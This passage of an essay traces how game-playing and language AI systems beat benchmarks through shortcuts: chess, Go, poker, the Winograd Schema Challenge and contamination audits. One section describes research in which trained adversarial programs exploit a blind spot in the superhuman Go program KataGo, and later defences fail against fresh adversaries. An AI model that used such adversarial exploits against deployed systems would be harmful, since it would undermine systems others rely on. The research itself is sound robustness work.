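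But Davis also argued that Hofstadter was right in a deeper sense. Kasparov had won in 1996 by stepping back from the game to work out what kind of opponent he faced, then exploiting its weaknesses. Davis accepted that a later program might overcome this advantage in a chess match, but held that a reasoner who can abstract would still be immeasurably more creative and adaptable than one who can't.

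Kasparov's capacity for abstraction was real and won him games, but a machine without it could compensate by searching further, so success at chess doesn't show that a player has it. Hsu and colleagues wrote in 1990 that many people thought a successful chess machine would prove either that thinking can be modelled or that chess does not involve thinking. Neither conclusion follows if, as Chollet argues, people and machines can acquire the same skill in different ways.

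### Why the chess method failed at Go

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory. A player captures a group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. A few weeks after Kasparov's defeat in 1997, George Johnson wrote in the *New York Times* that a computer victory over a human Go champion would be a sign that artificial intelligence was becoming as good as the real thing. Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, told Johnson that such a victory might take a hundred years.

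There were good technical reasons to think Go would resist the methods that had worked for chess. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", observed in a remark quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki that chess programs rely on the limited branching of the tree of moves. A typical position offers about 35 moves in chess and about 250 in Go. Looking four plies ahead without pruning means examining 1.5 million positions in chess and nearly 4 billion in Go.

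The lack of an evaluation function was a worse problem. In chess, counting the pieces gives a rough idea of who is winning. In Go every stone has the same value, and whether a group is strong or doomed may depend on a fight that is still 50 moves away. Strong players judge this at a glance but have trouble explaining how. Without a good way to score positions at the end of each line, searching more lines doesn't help much.

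Most of the leading Go programs relied on knowledge that programmers had written by hand, such as libraries of patterns and rules for local fights. In the late 1990s they still lost to moderately good amateurs who gave them large head starts. Unlike chess, Go had a long record of narrow methods failing.

The attempts at Go came from several families of methods, so a shared blind spot is too simple an explanation for their failure. Bouzy and Cazenave's (2001) survey of computer Go covers heuristic search, machine learning, the automatic generation of knowledge, combinatorial game theory and mathematical morphology, a technique from image processing. It also covers Monte Carlo methods, which estimate a quantity by random sampling and turned out to be half of the solution.

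The physicist Bernd Brügmann wrote a Monte Carlo Go program in 1993. It ran on computers far slower than those of ten years later and played at a beginner's level on a small board, and few people followed it up. A list of methods tried would have included Monte Carlo, but people had put very little effort into it compared with hand-written knowledge. CIRG asked AI companies to note the effort behind each method in their search records. Without that information, one weak attempt can make a promising approach look exhausted.

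### Monte Carlo tree search

An unfinished game of Go is hard to judge, so Monte Carlo programs rely on finished games, which are easy to score. To evaluate a position, the program plays it out to the end many times with random or nearly random moves and counts how often each side wins. A single random game is almost no evidence of who is ahead, but the average over thousands gives some indication.

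In 2006 Rémi Coulom, the author of a program named Crazy Stone, combined these random games with a growing tree of moves. The method, Monte Carlo tree search, repeats four steps:

1. Starting from the current position, follow the most promising moves until reaching the edge of the tree built so far.
2. Add a new position to the tree.
3. Play a random game from there to the end.
4. Record the result at every position along the path.

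It is hard to tell which moves are promising, because a move with a poor record may just have been unlucky. Also in 2006, Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári proposed a rule that gives each move a score of w/n + c√(ln N / n), where n is the number of games in which the program has tried the move, w is the number of those games it won, N is the number of games played from the position, and c is a constant. The first part of the formula favours moves that have done well, and the second favours moves the program has rarely tried.

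Suppose c is 1 and the program has played 110 games from some position. Move A has won 60 games out of 100, and move B has won 5 out of 10. A scores 0.6 + 0.22 = 0.82, while B scores 0.5 + 0.69 = 1.19, so the program tries B next. If B keeps losing, its score soon falls below A's. Over many repetitions the program spends most of its time on the best moves, so the tree grows deepest there, and nobody has to write an evaluation function.

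Computer Go improved quickly after that. In 2008 the program MoGo beat a professional, Kim MyungWan, with a head start of nine stones. In 2013 Crazy Stone beat another, Yoshio Ishida, with a head start of four. By then an observer should have given less weight to the decades of failure, because a new method was succeeding where the old ones had not. Still, few people expected a program to beat a top professional without a head start any time soon. In 2014 Coulom guessed that it might take another ten years.

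### AlphaGo

The other half of the solution came from the kind of neural network that had recently become good at recognising images. In December 2014, Chris Maddison and colleagues described a network that had learned to predict the moves of strong players. It beat GNU Go, a conventional program, in 97% of games without looking ahead. The network had learned from examples something like an expert's ability to see a good move at a glance, which programmers had never managed to write down as rules.

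David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind built AlphaGo from two kinds of network and Monte Carlo tree search. A policy network suggested likely moves, so that the search could ignore most of the 250 options. They trained it on about 30 million positions from human games until it predicted the human's move 57% of the time, then improved it by having it play against versions of itself. A value network estimated the probability of winning from a position, supplying the evaluation function that Go had lacked. AlphaGo scored each new position in its tree by averaging this estimate with the result of a fast simulated game.

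In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to none, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four to one. Silver and colleagues noted that AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions against Fan than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. It compensated by choosing positions better and judging them more accurately.

Before 2006, someone who judged only by the decades of failed Go programs would have been too confident that no shortcut existed. A more careful observer would have noticed that the serious effort had gone into hand-written knowledge, on machines that could not have trained AlphaGo's networks. That observer would have had reason to suspect that a shortcut had been missed, without knowing what it was. They could have revised their estimate in 2006 and again in late 2014, more than a year before Lee's defeat.

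### Is AlphaZero still narrow?

AlphaGo could play only Go, but DeepMind used a less narrow method for its successor, AlphaZero, which it introduced in 2017. AlphaZero started from random play and learned without any human games. The same algorithm became stronger than the leading earlier programs at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. In a 1,000-game chess match against the program Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest, while examining about 60,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 60 million.

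AlphaZero's algorithm is much more general than Deep Blue's, since DeepMind did not have to write an evaluation function for each game. But the trained systems were narrow, because the algorithm produced a separate network for each game, and the network that had learned chess could not play Go. That network needed 44 million games against itself to learn chess, far more than any person could play. Chollet's standard, described earlier, is how much experience a system needs to acquire a new skill, and by that standard AlphaZero learned inefficiently.

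The algorithm also had help that isn't available for most problems. DeepMind gave it the exact rules, so it could simulate any sequence of moves, and each game has two players, no hidden information and a clear result. A later version, MuZero, learned to predict the consequences of its moves without receiving the rules in advance, and it also mastered Atari video games. But it still had to train separately on each game, with a score to aim for.

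So AlphaZero is evidence for an ability to learn games of a certain kind, which is broader than skill at chess but much narrower than what Johnson had in mind in 1997. Bouzy and Cazenave expected methods for Go to be of interest in other domains, and they were right. Researchers have since applied Monte Carlo tree search to many planning problems. A method can be useful elsewhere even though a system that uses it to win at Go has no general intelligence.

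### What superhuman play did not show

A win at Go seems to show that a program understands Go, which is a less ambitious claim than that it has general intelligence. We would expect a program that beats every professional to be able to tell when a large group of its own stones is about to be captured. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues tested claims of this sort on KataGo, a freely available program that learned by playing itself, much as AlphaZero did, and plays far better than any human.

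The researchers trained a second program, an adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It played a very large number of games against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use KataGo's own network to predict its replies. The first adversary they trained won by getting KataGo to pass too early, when the computer scoring rules gave the adversary the win but a human referee would have given it to KataGo. This was close to a scoring exploit, and critics said it had little to do with Go.

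The researchers then blocked that trick and trained a new adversary. It let KataGo surround a small group of the adversary's stones with a ring, and then slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo didn't respond until it was too late to save the ring, which could contain a large part of its stones. This adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings well above human strength, although amateurs could easily beat the adversary. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, learned the pattern and used it without a computer's help to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program.

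Professionals and rival programs had lost to programs of this type for years without exposing the weakness, because they were trying to play well, and good play seldom produces such rings. As with the network that told stars from moons by their position, tests drawn from ordinary games could not distinguish a program that judges all groups correctly from one that judges only ordinary groups correctly. The years of victories were evidence of little more than strength against opponents who play normally.

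KataGo's developers added positions of this kind to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), by Tom Tseng and colleagues, tested that defence and others. Each helped against the old attacks, but none withstood a newly trained adversary. The new adversaries won 91% of games against the version trained on the added positions, 81% against one that the researchers had trained through several rounds of attack and repair, and 78% against one with a different type of network. Most of the successful attacks were still variations on the ring.

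These experiments are somewhat unfair to KataGo, because nobody can train for millions of games against a frozen copy of Lee Sedol, and such training might expose strange weaknesses in people too. But a human professional who lost to the ring once would probably recognize it and avoid it in the next game. KataGo made the same mistake in game after game, and repeated retraining did not fully remove it. Levy in 1984 and Kasparov in 1996 had also won by finding mistakes that their computer opponents could not stop making.

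### Does poker require reading people?

Poker players can't see one another's cards, so they have to guess what their opponents hold. A good player sometimes bluffs by betting heavily on a weak hand, and tries to tell when others are bluffing. People naturally concluded that the game requires psychology. In *The Challenge of Poker* (2002), Darse Billings and colleagues at the University of Alberta, who wrote some of the first strong poker programs, said that no poker strategy was complete without a good model of the opponent.

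A small example shows why a program can do without one. Suppose there are 100 chips in the pot and one betting decision left. Half the time Ann holds a hand that is certain to win, and otherwise one that is certain to lose. Bob cannot tell which. Ann can bet 100 chips or check, which means betting nothing. If she bets, Bob can fold and give up the pot, or call by matching her 100 chips.

Suppose Ann always bets with the winning hand and bluffs with half of her losing hands. Then one-third of her bets are bluffs. If Bob calls, he loses 100 chips two-thirds of the time and gains 200 one-third of the time, for an average of zero, which is also what he gets by folding. Ann therefore collects an average of 75 chips per hand however Bob plays. If she never bluffed, Bob could hold her average to 50 by always folding to her bets.

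Ann doesn't need to read Bob's face or remember how he has played, because the right frequency of bluffing follows from the sizes of the bet and the pot. But her strategy wins less than she could against a predictable opponent. If she knew that Bob always called, she could average 100 chips by never bluffing, and if she knew that he always folded, she could get 100 by betting every time. Reading opponents is a skill that earns more from weak players, but it isn't necessary for beating strong ones.

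A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only their own. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player using an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average to any opponent, provided the players alternate positions so that neither benefits from acting last. In poker, an opponent who also plays perfectly breaks even on average, and one who makes costly mistakes loses money. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that such strategies exist for finite games of this kind. So it could already be known in 2002 that two-player poker had a shortcut around psychology, but not whether a computer could find it.

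### Counterfactual regret minimisation

The most successful way to find it starts from a simple learning rule, regret matching. The regret for an action is the total a player would have earned by always taking that action, minus the total the player actually earned. The player then chooses each action with probability proportional to its regret, ignoring actions with negative regret.

In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a win scores +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. If a player picks rock and the opponent picks paper, the player scores −1. Paper would have scored 0 and scissors +1, so the regrets are 0 for rock, 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. In the next round the player therefore chooses paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3.

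Suppose the player next picks scissors and the opponent picks rock. The player scores −1 again, while rock would have scored 0 and paper +1, so the new regrets are 1 for rock and 2 for paper. Adding these to the earlier regrets gives 1 for rock, 3 for paper and 2 for scissors, so the next probabilities are 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. If two copies of the program play each other by this rule, their choices keep shifting, but each copy's average strategy over all the rounds approaches the equilibrium of one-third for each action.

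Poker involves a long series of decisions rather than one. In 2007, Martin Zinkevich and colleagues at Alberta extended the rule to handle this with an algorithm called counterfactual regret minimisation. It keeps a separate set of regrets for every situation a player could face, defined by the player's own cards, the shared cards on the table and the betting so far. It weights each regret by the probability that chance and the opponent's actions would lead to that situation if the player were trying to reach it.

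Zinkevich and colleagues proved that keeping all of these local regrets low also keeps the regret for the whole game low. If each player's average regret per game is at most ε, neither can gain more than 2ε by switching from the average strategy. The bound on ε is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, so four times as much computing halves it. The program practises against itself, without learning anything about people, until an opponent could gain almost nothing by exploiting its strategy.

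### From limit hold'em to six players

The first target was two-player limit Texas hold'em, in which the size of every bet is fixed. In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues announced that they had essentially solved it, using 4,800 processor cores for 68 days. A perfect opponent could win less than one-thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two compulsory bets that open a hand) per game against their strategy. Someone who played against it 12 hours a day for 70 years could not tell with confidence that it fell short of perfect play.

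No-limit hold'em, in which players can bet any amount they have, is too large to solve this way. Programs therefore compute a rough strategy in advance, or train neural networks to estimate the value of a situation, and then work out the details during play. Three of them beat professionals:

| Program | Players at the table | Human opponents | Hands | Average win, in thousandths of a big blind per hand |
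|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack (2017) | 2 | 33 professionals, one at a time | 44,852 | 492 |
| Libratus (2017) | 2 | 4 leading specialists, one at a time | 120,000 | 147 |
| Pluribus (2019) | 6 | 5 professionals at once | 10,000 | 48 |

A player who folded every hand in the two-player game would lose 750 on this scale, so DeepStack's opponents did only somewhat better than that. DeepStack's margin partly reflects the opponents it faced. Only 11 of the 33 finished the 3,000 hands the researchers had asked them to play, and most did not specialise in the two-player game. Libratus won by less against much stronger opponents, and its match was long enough to make luck a very unlikely explanation. The evidence for Pluribus is weaker. Its margin was slightly less than twice the standard error, so a program with no advantage would have done that well about 3% of the time. However, Pluribus also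 won a second experiment, in which one professional at a time played against five copies of it.

Libratus did use information from its opponents, but only to fix weaknesses in its own strategy. Each night it checked which of the professionals' bet sizes its strategy handled poorly and computed better responses to them. It did not model how any particular person liked to play.

As with chess, an observer could have followed this progress as it happened. By 2007 the new algorithm could solve simplified versions of limit hold'em with 10^12 states, about a hundred times more than earlier methods could. Alberta's program Polaris narrowly lost to two professionals at the limit game that year and beat a team of professionals in 2008. In the no-limit game, Libratus's predecessor Claudico lost to four professionals over 80,000 hands in 2015, by about 0.09 big blinds per hand. A record of the loss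 alone would not have shown how close the method already was. Libratus won less than two years later.

Six-player poker is different, because von Neumann's guarantee covers only two players. With more players, even a perfect equilibrium strategy can lose, since one opponent's mistakes may benefit another opponent. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, who built both Libratus and Pluribus, had no proof that their methods would work with six players. They computed Pluribus's basic strategy in eight days on a single server, which they estimated would cost less than $150 at cloud prices. Most earlier research had focused on two players, so the lack of a winning six-player program before 2019 was only weak evidence that the game required an ability to read people.

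## Why did years of failure not protect the Winograd schema test?

Nobody invented chess, Go or poker to test machines, so it is not very surprising that narrow programs could win at them. The Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of short pronoun puzzles, was designed to keep shortcuts out. For about seven years, programs did little better than guessing. Then, between mid-2018 and late 2019, the best score rose from about 57% to 90%, close to what people get. Two of the test's three designers later concluded that the winning programs still lacked reliable common sense.

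### How twin sentences defeat simple rules

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd schema test in 2010 as a replacement for the Turing test, which rewards a machine for deceiving its judge. *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, by Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, described the new test in full in 2012. One famous example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." The word "it" means the trophy, but changing "big" to "small" makes it mean the suitcase.

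A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in only a word or two, and the difference changes which of two nouns a pronoun refers to. The word that differs is called the "special word". The schemas are named after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis had a pair in which councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence or because "they" advocated violence. In the test, a program sees one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, and picks one of the two nouns.

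Suppose a program always picks the noun nearest to the pronoun. It will answer "the suitcase" whether the special word is "big" or "small". Since the correct answer changes with the special word, the program gets one sentence right and the other wrong in every pair, and scores 50% on average. The same argument proves that no program that ignores the special word can do better, whether it always picks the first noun or follows a much more complicated rule.

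The proof doesn't cover rules that use the special word. "The Winograd Schema Challenge" rejects a pair in which some women stop taking pills because they are "pregnant" or "carcinogenic". Only the women can be pregnant and only the pills can be carcinogenic, so a program could ignore the rest of the sentence. The paper also rejects a pair in which a racecar zooms past a school bus because it is going so "fast" or "slow", since texts often mention racecars and speed together. Replacing the racecar with a delivery truck solved the problem. The test was meant to be "Google-proof", meaning that no obvious statistical test on a large body of text would reliably find the answers.

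The authors relied mostly on their own sense of the language to judge whether a pair was Google-proof. For some doubtful pairs, they compared how many pages Google found for different phrases, and advised readers to take the results with "several grains of salt". Their search for shortcuts was therefore much more thorough for some shortcuts than for others, since they had a proof against rules that ignore the special word but only rough checks and intuition against statistics. For Winograd's councillors, they thought it "wildly implausible" that statistics could make a program switch its answer.

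They also argued that because people can answer such questions only by using what they know about the world, a program would need commonsense knowledge of space, time, emotions and much else. Levesque and colleagues left the choice of method open, and wrote that if statistical approaches worked better, "so be it". But they added that a program that used only statistics, with nothing resembling reasoning, would be contrary to the spirit of the test.

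### The warnings

Several people predicted early on that programs would pass the test without common sense. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) collect these warnings in their history of the test, *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, and accept that the critics were right.

Douglas Hofstadter had once thought that a chess champion would have to be generally intelligent, but he had become much more suspicious of such claims. In February 2011 he wrote to Ernest Davis, one of the test's authors, that a prize would lead clever engineers to find "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" for this one type of sentence, and that they would have no reason to take on the much larger problem of understanding language. Two months later Ed Hovy, a language researcher, told Leora Morgenstern, another author, that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve the test. In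 2012 Craig Boutilier observed that people usually solve such challenges sooner or later, and asked the authors whether a pass alone would convince them that a program was intelligent. Dan Weld argued in 2015 that researchers would find ways to game any narrow test.

None of these critics described a method that would work. They reasoned from what had happened to earlier challenges, which is a good way to estimate how likely it is that a shortcut exists before anyone has searched for one.

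In *What can go wrong with the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Davis (2015) tried to list the shortcuts. The worst outcome, in Davis's view, would be a program that could solve halves of Winograd schemas and do nothing else. Davis described three ways this might happen:

- The strict rules for writing schemas might leave detectable traces. For instance, the special word often comes at the end of the sentence, so a program might guess the missing twin and then compare the two. Davis thought that finding the twin would be harder than answering the question.
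- There might be only a limited number of possible schemas, apart from trivial variations, and someone could write a separate routine for each. Davis could not rule this out, but doubted that anyone would do so much work for so little.
- The authors might have habits of style that gave away answers. Davis replied that they had published too few examples for a program to learn these habits.

Davis then turned to a less embarrassing possibility, a purely statistical program that was good at difficult pronouns in general. He would have been disappointed by such a program but would have given it the prize, though he thought it "extremely unlikely" to appear. He added that if statistical techniques were enough to work out what pronouns refer to, they were probably enough for intelligence generally.

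So three years before this kind of method won, one of the authors had already imagined it and published a low estimate of its chances. A blind spot can persist even after someone has thought of the shortcut, if nobody has built a program that could find it.

Charles Ortiz and others had suggested making programs explain their answers. Davis rejected this because it would complicate the scoring, and because people also explain such things badly. If asked how they know that a sack of potatoes had to be moved before the bag of flour underneath, they will just say that the potatoes were on top. Davis preferred to mix the schemas with an equal number of hard pronouns from ordinary text and set the pass mark at about 85%. A program with a trick that worked only on schemas would get all the schemas right but only half of the other pronouns, for a total of 75%.

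### How hard had anyone tried?

The organisers held only one contest, in New York in July 2016. Nuance Communications, a speech-recognition company, offered $25,000 to any program that scored at least 90% and came within five points of human performance. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz report in *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16* that four teams entered six programs.

The Winograd Schema Challenge was held only once. Its first round had 60 pronoun questions, most of them from published books and other ordinary text. These were not Winograd schemas, because they had no twins. The organisers had prepared a second round of real schemas for programs that did well enough in the first, but none did, so no program was tested on a Winograd schema.

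The best score in the contest as run was 48%. People often cite 58%, which was the best score after the organisers had corrected some punctuation in the input files. Ortiz told IEEE Spectrum that random answers would have scored 44%, while people scored a little over 90%. With 60 questions, even 58% is only about two standard errors above guessing.

Three of the teams mostly used knowledge-based methods, in which a program applies rules of reasoning to stored facts about the world. According to Kocijan and colleagues, these programs generally had only the facts needed for the published examples and did no better than chance on new ones. The fourth team, led by Quan Liu in China, entered three versions of a neural network.

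Work published outside the contest had similar results. One reasoning program solved 84.2% of the schemas when a person prepared the sentences and supplied the background knowledge, but fewer than half when it had to process the sentences automatically. Another scored 69% on a selected group of schemas but no better than chance on a different group. In 2018 a rule-based program that searched the web for relevant knowledge scored 57.1% on the standard collection of 273 sentences. Kocijan and colleagues describe it as the first program to beat chance on the whole set.

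By early 2018, attempts on the test amounted to one contest and a modest number of papers, and most of the researchers had been trying to pass it as its designers intended. Their failures were evidence that common sense is hard to program, but little evidence about whether the test had shortcuts, since few people had looked for any. As with chess, most of the failed attempts had tried to copy human thinking.

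The test's designers had even discouraged people from working on the schemas. They published no training set, and Davis wrote in 2015 that researchers should study pronouns in general instead of Winograd schemas. This was a sensible way to keep people from tailoring programs to the test, but it also gave up the confidence that cryptographers get from open attacks on their ciphers. Six contest entries that relied on a few related methods might not be much stronger evidence against shortcuts than a single failed attempt.

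Experts still took the difficulty seriously. At a conference in early 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, asked a panel of leading researchers to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident nobody would achieve within two years. After a silence, one named Winograd schemas. Recent scores had been between 50 and 60%, and the panellist was quite confident that no technique would raise them to 80 or 90% in that time.

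The panellist was right, but only just. The best score on the standard collection rose from about 71% in early 2019 to 90% by November. A forecaster can correctly expect a test to last two more years without having much reason to think it has no shortcut.

By then the contest was over. The organisers had offered to hold it again in 2018, but Commonsense Reasoning, the group that promoted it, later announced that Nuance had stopped sponsoring it and that the prize was no longer offered.

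### How language models solved it

The method that worked began with *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning* (Trinh and Le, 2018), which replaced the pronoun with each noun in turn and used a language model to estimate which version of the sentence was more probable. In the trophy example, the two versions contain "because the trophy is too big" and "because the suitcase is too big".

Trinh and Le usually got better results by scoring only the words after the noun. Suppose a model gives "is too big" a probability of 0.003 after "the trophy" and 0.001 after "the suitcase". The program will correctly pick the trophy. If it scored the whole sentence, it would also count the probability of the noun itself. If the model gave "the suitcase" five times the probability of "the trophy" at that point, this would outweigh the trophy's threefold advantage on the later words, and the program would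 pick the suitcase.

A single model trained on books scored 56.4% on the 273 sentences, and ten models together scored 61.5%. Trinh and Le then searched a huge collection of web pages for the documents whose wording overlapped most with the test questions. They trained four more models on the top 0.1%, nearly a million documents, most of them stories. All 14 models together scored 63.7%. This result is slightly less impressive than it looks because the selection fitted the training text to the test, though without using the answers.

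A score of 63.7% on 273 questions was still far above chance. The models also seemed to use the right part of the sentence. In 97 of the 133 cases Trinh and Le examined, the special word was one of the two words that contributed most to the choice. They took this as a sign of "a good grasp of commonsense knowledge", but that description seems too strong for a system that got more than a third of the questions wrong.

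Meanwhile, other researchers had made language models look worse at the task than they were by changing how the question was asked. In 2018 a group of language tests called GLUE included reworded Winograd schemas. For instance, a program read the sentence about the councillors and had to say whether it followed that the demonstrators feared violence. Programs based on BERT, a new language model from Google, did no better than always giving the most common answer. In 2019 Vid Kocijan and colleagues turned the questions back into pronoun problems, and BERT's score rose to about 75%.

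Kocijan was a graduate student, as Hovy had predicted. His team had trained BERT further on two sets of examples. For the first, they took Wikipedia passages in which the same noun occurred twice, hid the second occurrence, and had the model work out which noun was missing. The other contained 1,322 pronoun puzzles that students had helped write. In May 2019 their system scored 72.5% on the standard collection, while another team's BERT system without such training had scored about 60%.

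In November 2019, Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues reached 90.1% with RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained longer and on more text. They had trained it further on WinoGrande, a collection of about 44,000 similar puzzles. They had paid online workers to write the puzzles and automatically filtered part of the collection to remove easy items.

| Date | System | Further training on pronoun puzzles or similar examples | Score on the 273 sentences |
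|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Rule-based program with web searches | None | 57.1% |
| June 2018 | 14 language models | None, but some text chosen to resemble the questions | 63.7% |
| Early 2019 | GPT-2 | None | 70.7% |
| May 2019 | BERT | Gaps in Wikipedia text and 1,322 puzzles | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa | WinoGrande | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | None | 88.3% |

People who took a test of 143 of these sentences scored 92.1%. GPT-3's result in the last row is in some ways more striking than RoBERTa's, because OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only to predict text. It came within four points of the human score without further training on pronoun puzzles.

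### What the audits found

Once programs began to do well, researchers looked much harder for shortcuts. They found several, but it is not clear how much of the success these shortcuts explain.

Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2018), in *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks*, asked people to pick out the sentences in the test that a program could solve by word association alone, and found 37 among the 273. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house and the speaker has to get "it" repaired or removed. People write about repairing roofs far more often than about repairing trees, so the pair was not Google-proof.

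A program that got these 37 right and guessed the rest would score about 57%, which is what the rule-based program scored in 2018. But these simple associations can't explain the later scores. RoBERTa answered 246 sentences correctly, so even if it got all 37 of these right, it also got 209 of the other 236 right, or 89%.

Trichelair and colleagues also swapped the two nouns wherever the sentence would still make sense. "Jim yelled at Kevin because he was so upset" can become "Kevin yelled at Jim because he was so upset", and the answer should change from Jim to Kevin. The language models they tested did worse on the swapped sentences, so some of the models' answers had depended on the particular names or their order.

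*Back to Square One* (Elazar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gave three explanations for the high scores: lax scoring, remaining artefacts in the sentences, and knowledge that had leaked from large training sets. The scoring was lax because it gave credit for each sentence separately. A program can get 75% of the sentences right while solving both sentences in only half the pairs. If a program has to solve both to get any credit, guessing scores 25% instead of 50%, and a program that ignores the special word scores zero.

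Existing models performed significantly worse when the scoring, the form of the task and the training were corrected. Kocijan and colleagues agree with the criticism but note that its main limitation is its focus on models with further training on similar puzzles, so it does not explain the success of models like GPT-3.

Contamination is a more likely explanation for part of GPT-3's score. The schemas had been on the web since 2011, and researchers had quoted them in hundreds of articles. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) cites counts showing that one large public training set contains 58.2% of the schemas and another contains about 30%.

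To find out how much familiarity matters, Gevers and colleagues took 100 of the original sentences and 100 from WinoGrande's test set, whose answers had never been public. They rewrote each so that the missing noun came at the end. The trophy sentence, for example, might end "and the thing that is too big is the ...". They tested ten models released between 2022 and 2024. On average, rewriting lowered the models' scores by 24 points on the famous sentences and by 9 points on the WinoGrande ones. Every model's score fell more on the famous sentences, and the average score after rewriting was about 58% on both sets.

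This looks like good evidence that the models had an advantage on sentences they had seen. It is weaker evidence that they couldn't solve unfamiliar ones, because Gevers and colleagues had to change the scoring as well as the wording. With the noun at the end, there are no later words to score, so the program has to compare the probabilities of the nouns themselves. Trinh and Le had generally got better results by leaving those probabilities out. Gevers and colleagues regard the new scoring as fairer, since the model has to choose the noun from the context alone, but it could lower a model's score even if the model understood the sentence just as well.

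Memorisation cannot explain the whole fall. Gevers and colleagues also tested Pythia, whose public training set contained none of the WinoGrande validation sentences. The largest version's score still fell from 63% to 52% when they rewrote the sentences.

A different kind of audit checks whether a program that solves schemas can also handle ordinary pronouns. The schemas were supposed to be the hard cases, so a system that does better on them should also do better on easy ones. Porada and Cheung (2024), in *Solving the Challenge Set without Solving the Task*, tested this assumption on 11 sets of pronoun problems, six from ordinary text and five in the style of Winograd schemas. They compared Llama 3.1 70B, a general language model given 32 worked examples, with Maverick, a specialist program trained on text in which experts had marked what each pronoun referred to.

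| Problems | Llama 3.1 70B | Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Original Winograd schemas | 82% | 71% |
| OntoGUM (varied ordinary text) | 84% | 90% |
| PreCo (texts from English exams) | 88% | 94% |

The ranking reversed, so the assumption was false. Porada and Cheung suggest that this happened because the right noun in a Winograd schema is the one that makes the most natural sentence when it replaces the pronoun, and language models learn to judge how natural a sentence is. In ordinary text, a pronoun can refer to a noun that isn't a natural substitute for it.

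But the title of their paper makes the result sound worse for language models than it is. Llama solved more than 80% of the ordinary problems, where guessing would have got half, so whatever it was doing worked on ordinary pronouns too. On the test Davis proposed in 2015, an equal mixture of schemas and ordinary pronouns, Llama would score about 83% if the ordinary pronouns came from OntoGUM. This is just below Davis's pass mark of 85%, but well above the 75% that a trick confined to schemas could reach. Davis wanted difficult sentences for the ordinary half, and the OntoGUM sentences were not selected for difficulty, so Llama might have done worse on the mixture he had in mind.

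Models have had more trouble recognising the reason for an answer than choosing the answer. Several groups collected right and wrong explanations for the answers to Winograd schemas and asked models to tell them apart. Kocijan and colleagues reported in 2022 that models which chose the right noun often could not choose the right explanation. This supports Ortiz's suggestion that programs should have to explain their answers, though a program might also learn to recognise good explanations by their style.

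These audits are a poor guide to how the best current models would do on the stricter versions, because the newest models in the studies by Gevers and by Porada date from 2024 and developers have since released much stronger ones. Results varied widely even among older models. GPT-4 scored 87.5% on WinoGrande in 2023, against 94% for people, while some of the smaller models that Gevers and colleagues tested were close to chance.

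### A shortcut, or an early form of something general?

Kocijan and colleagues concluded that machines had passed the test by using a shortcut, and they drew four lessons. Researchers should be careful about using one task as a stand-in for a much larger ability. They should not assume that a machine must do a task the way people do. A test should cover as much of its subject as possible, but the schemas hardly touched on ethics, crafts, or what people believe about one another's beliefs. Finally, tests that are easy to score are often poor measures of the ability in question. Requiring an explanation for each answer might have delayed the machines' success, but Kocijan and colleagues thought they would then have ended up arguing over how to mark the explanations.

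The whole case for the test depended on the assumption that a program would have to use the same methods as people. Levesque and colleagues were probably right that people use knowledge of trophies and suitcases to understand the sentence, but they had much less reason to think that nothing else would work. Years of failed programs seemed to support them, mainly because the programmers had made the same assumption.

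RoBERTa's success fits the description of a shortcut well. Sakaguchi's team had trained it on thousands of similar puzzles, and their system could only choose between two nouns. It might have learned that small things fit into large ones but been able to use this only to resolve pronouns. Its score was therefore weak evidence of common sense, even though it was almost as high as a person's.

It is harder to say that GPT-3 used a shortcut, because that requires independent evidence that it lacked common sense. Kocijan and colleagues point out that language models often gave nonsensical or plainly wrong answers, and this was true of the models of 2020 to 2022. But these errors show that the models' common sense was unreliable, and they may still have had some. Contamination makes the evidence even harder to interpret, since nobody can tell from the score alone how many of the answers GPT-3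 had seen.

The alternative reading is that the schemas fell to an early and unreliable form of a general method. Nobody had to write down any facts about trophies, and scores rose as developers built larger models and trained them on more text. The same approach later produced general-purpose systems that could do far more than resolve pronouns, whereas Deep Blue's chess knowledge had no other use. Dismissing Trinh and Le's 63.7% as one more narrow trick would have been accurate about their 14 models but would have badly underestimated the method.

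Davis wrote in 2015 that if statistics were enough to resolve pronouns, they were probably enough for intelligence generally. When statistical systems later succeeded, he and his co-authors concluded instead, in their 2022 history, that resolving pronouns required less intelligence than they had thought. Either conclusion was reasonable, because a surprising pass may mean that the system is more intelligent than expected or that the test requires less intelligence.

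## What did a late search for shortcuts reveal about reading comprehension tests?

The designers of the Winograd schemas looked for shortcuts before they published their test, though not very thoroughly. For the large reading comprehension tests of the 2010s, researchers did most of the searching after programs had begun to score well. These tests give a program a passage and a question, and are meant to measure whether it understands the passage well enough to answer. Researchers published hundreds of papers on them, often without checking how well a program could do if it never saw the passage.

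### Questions made from news summaries

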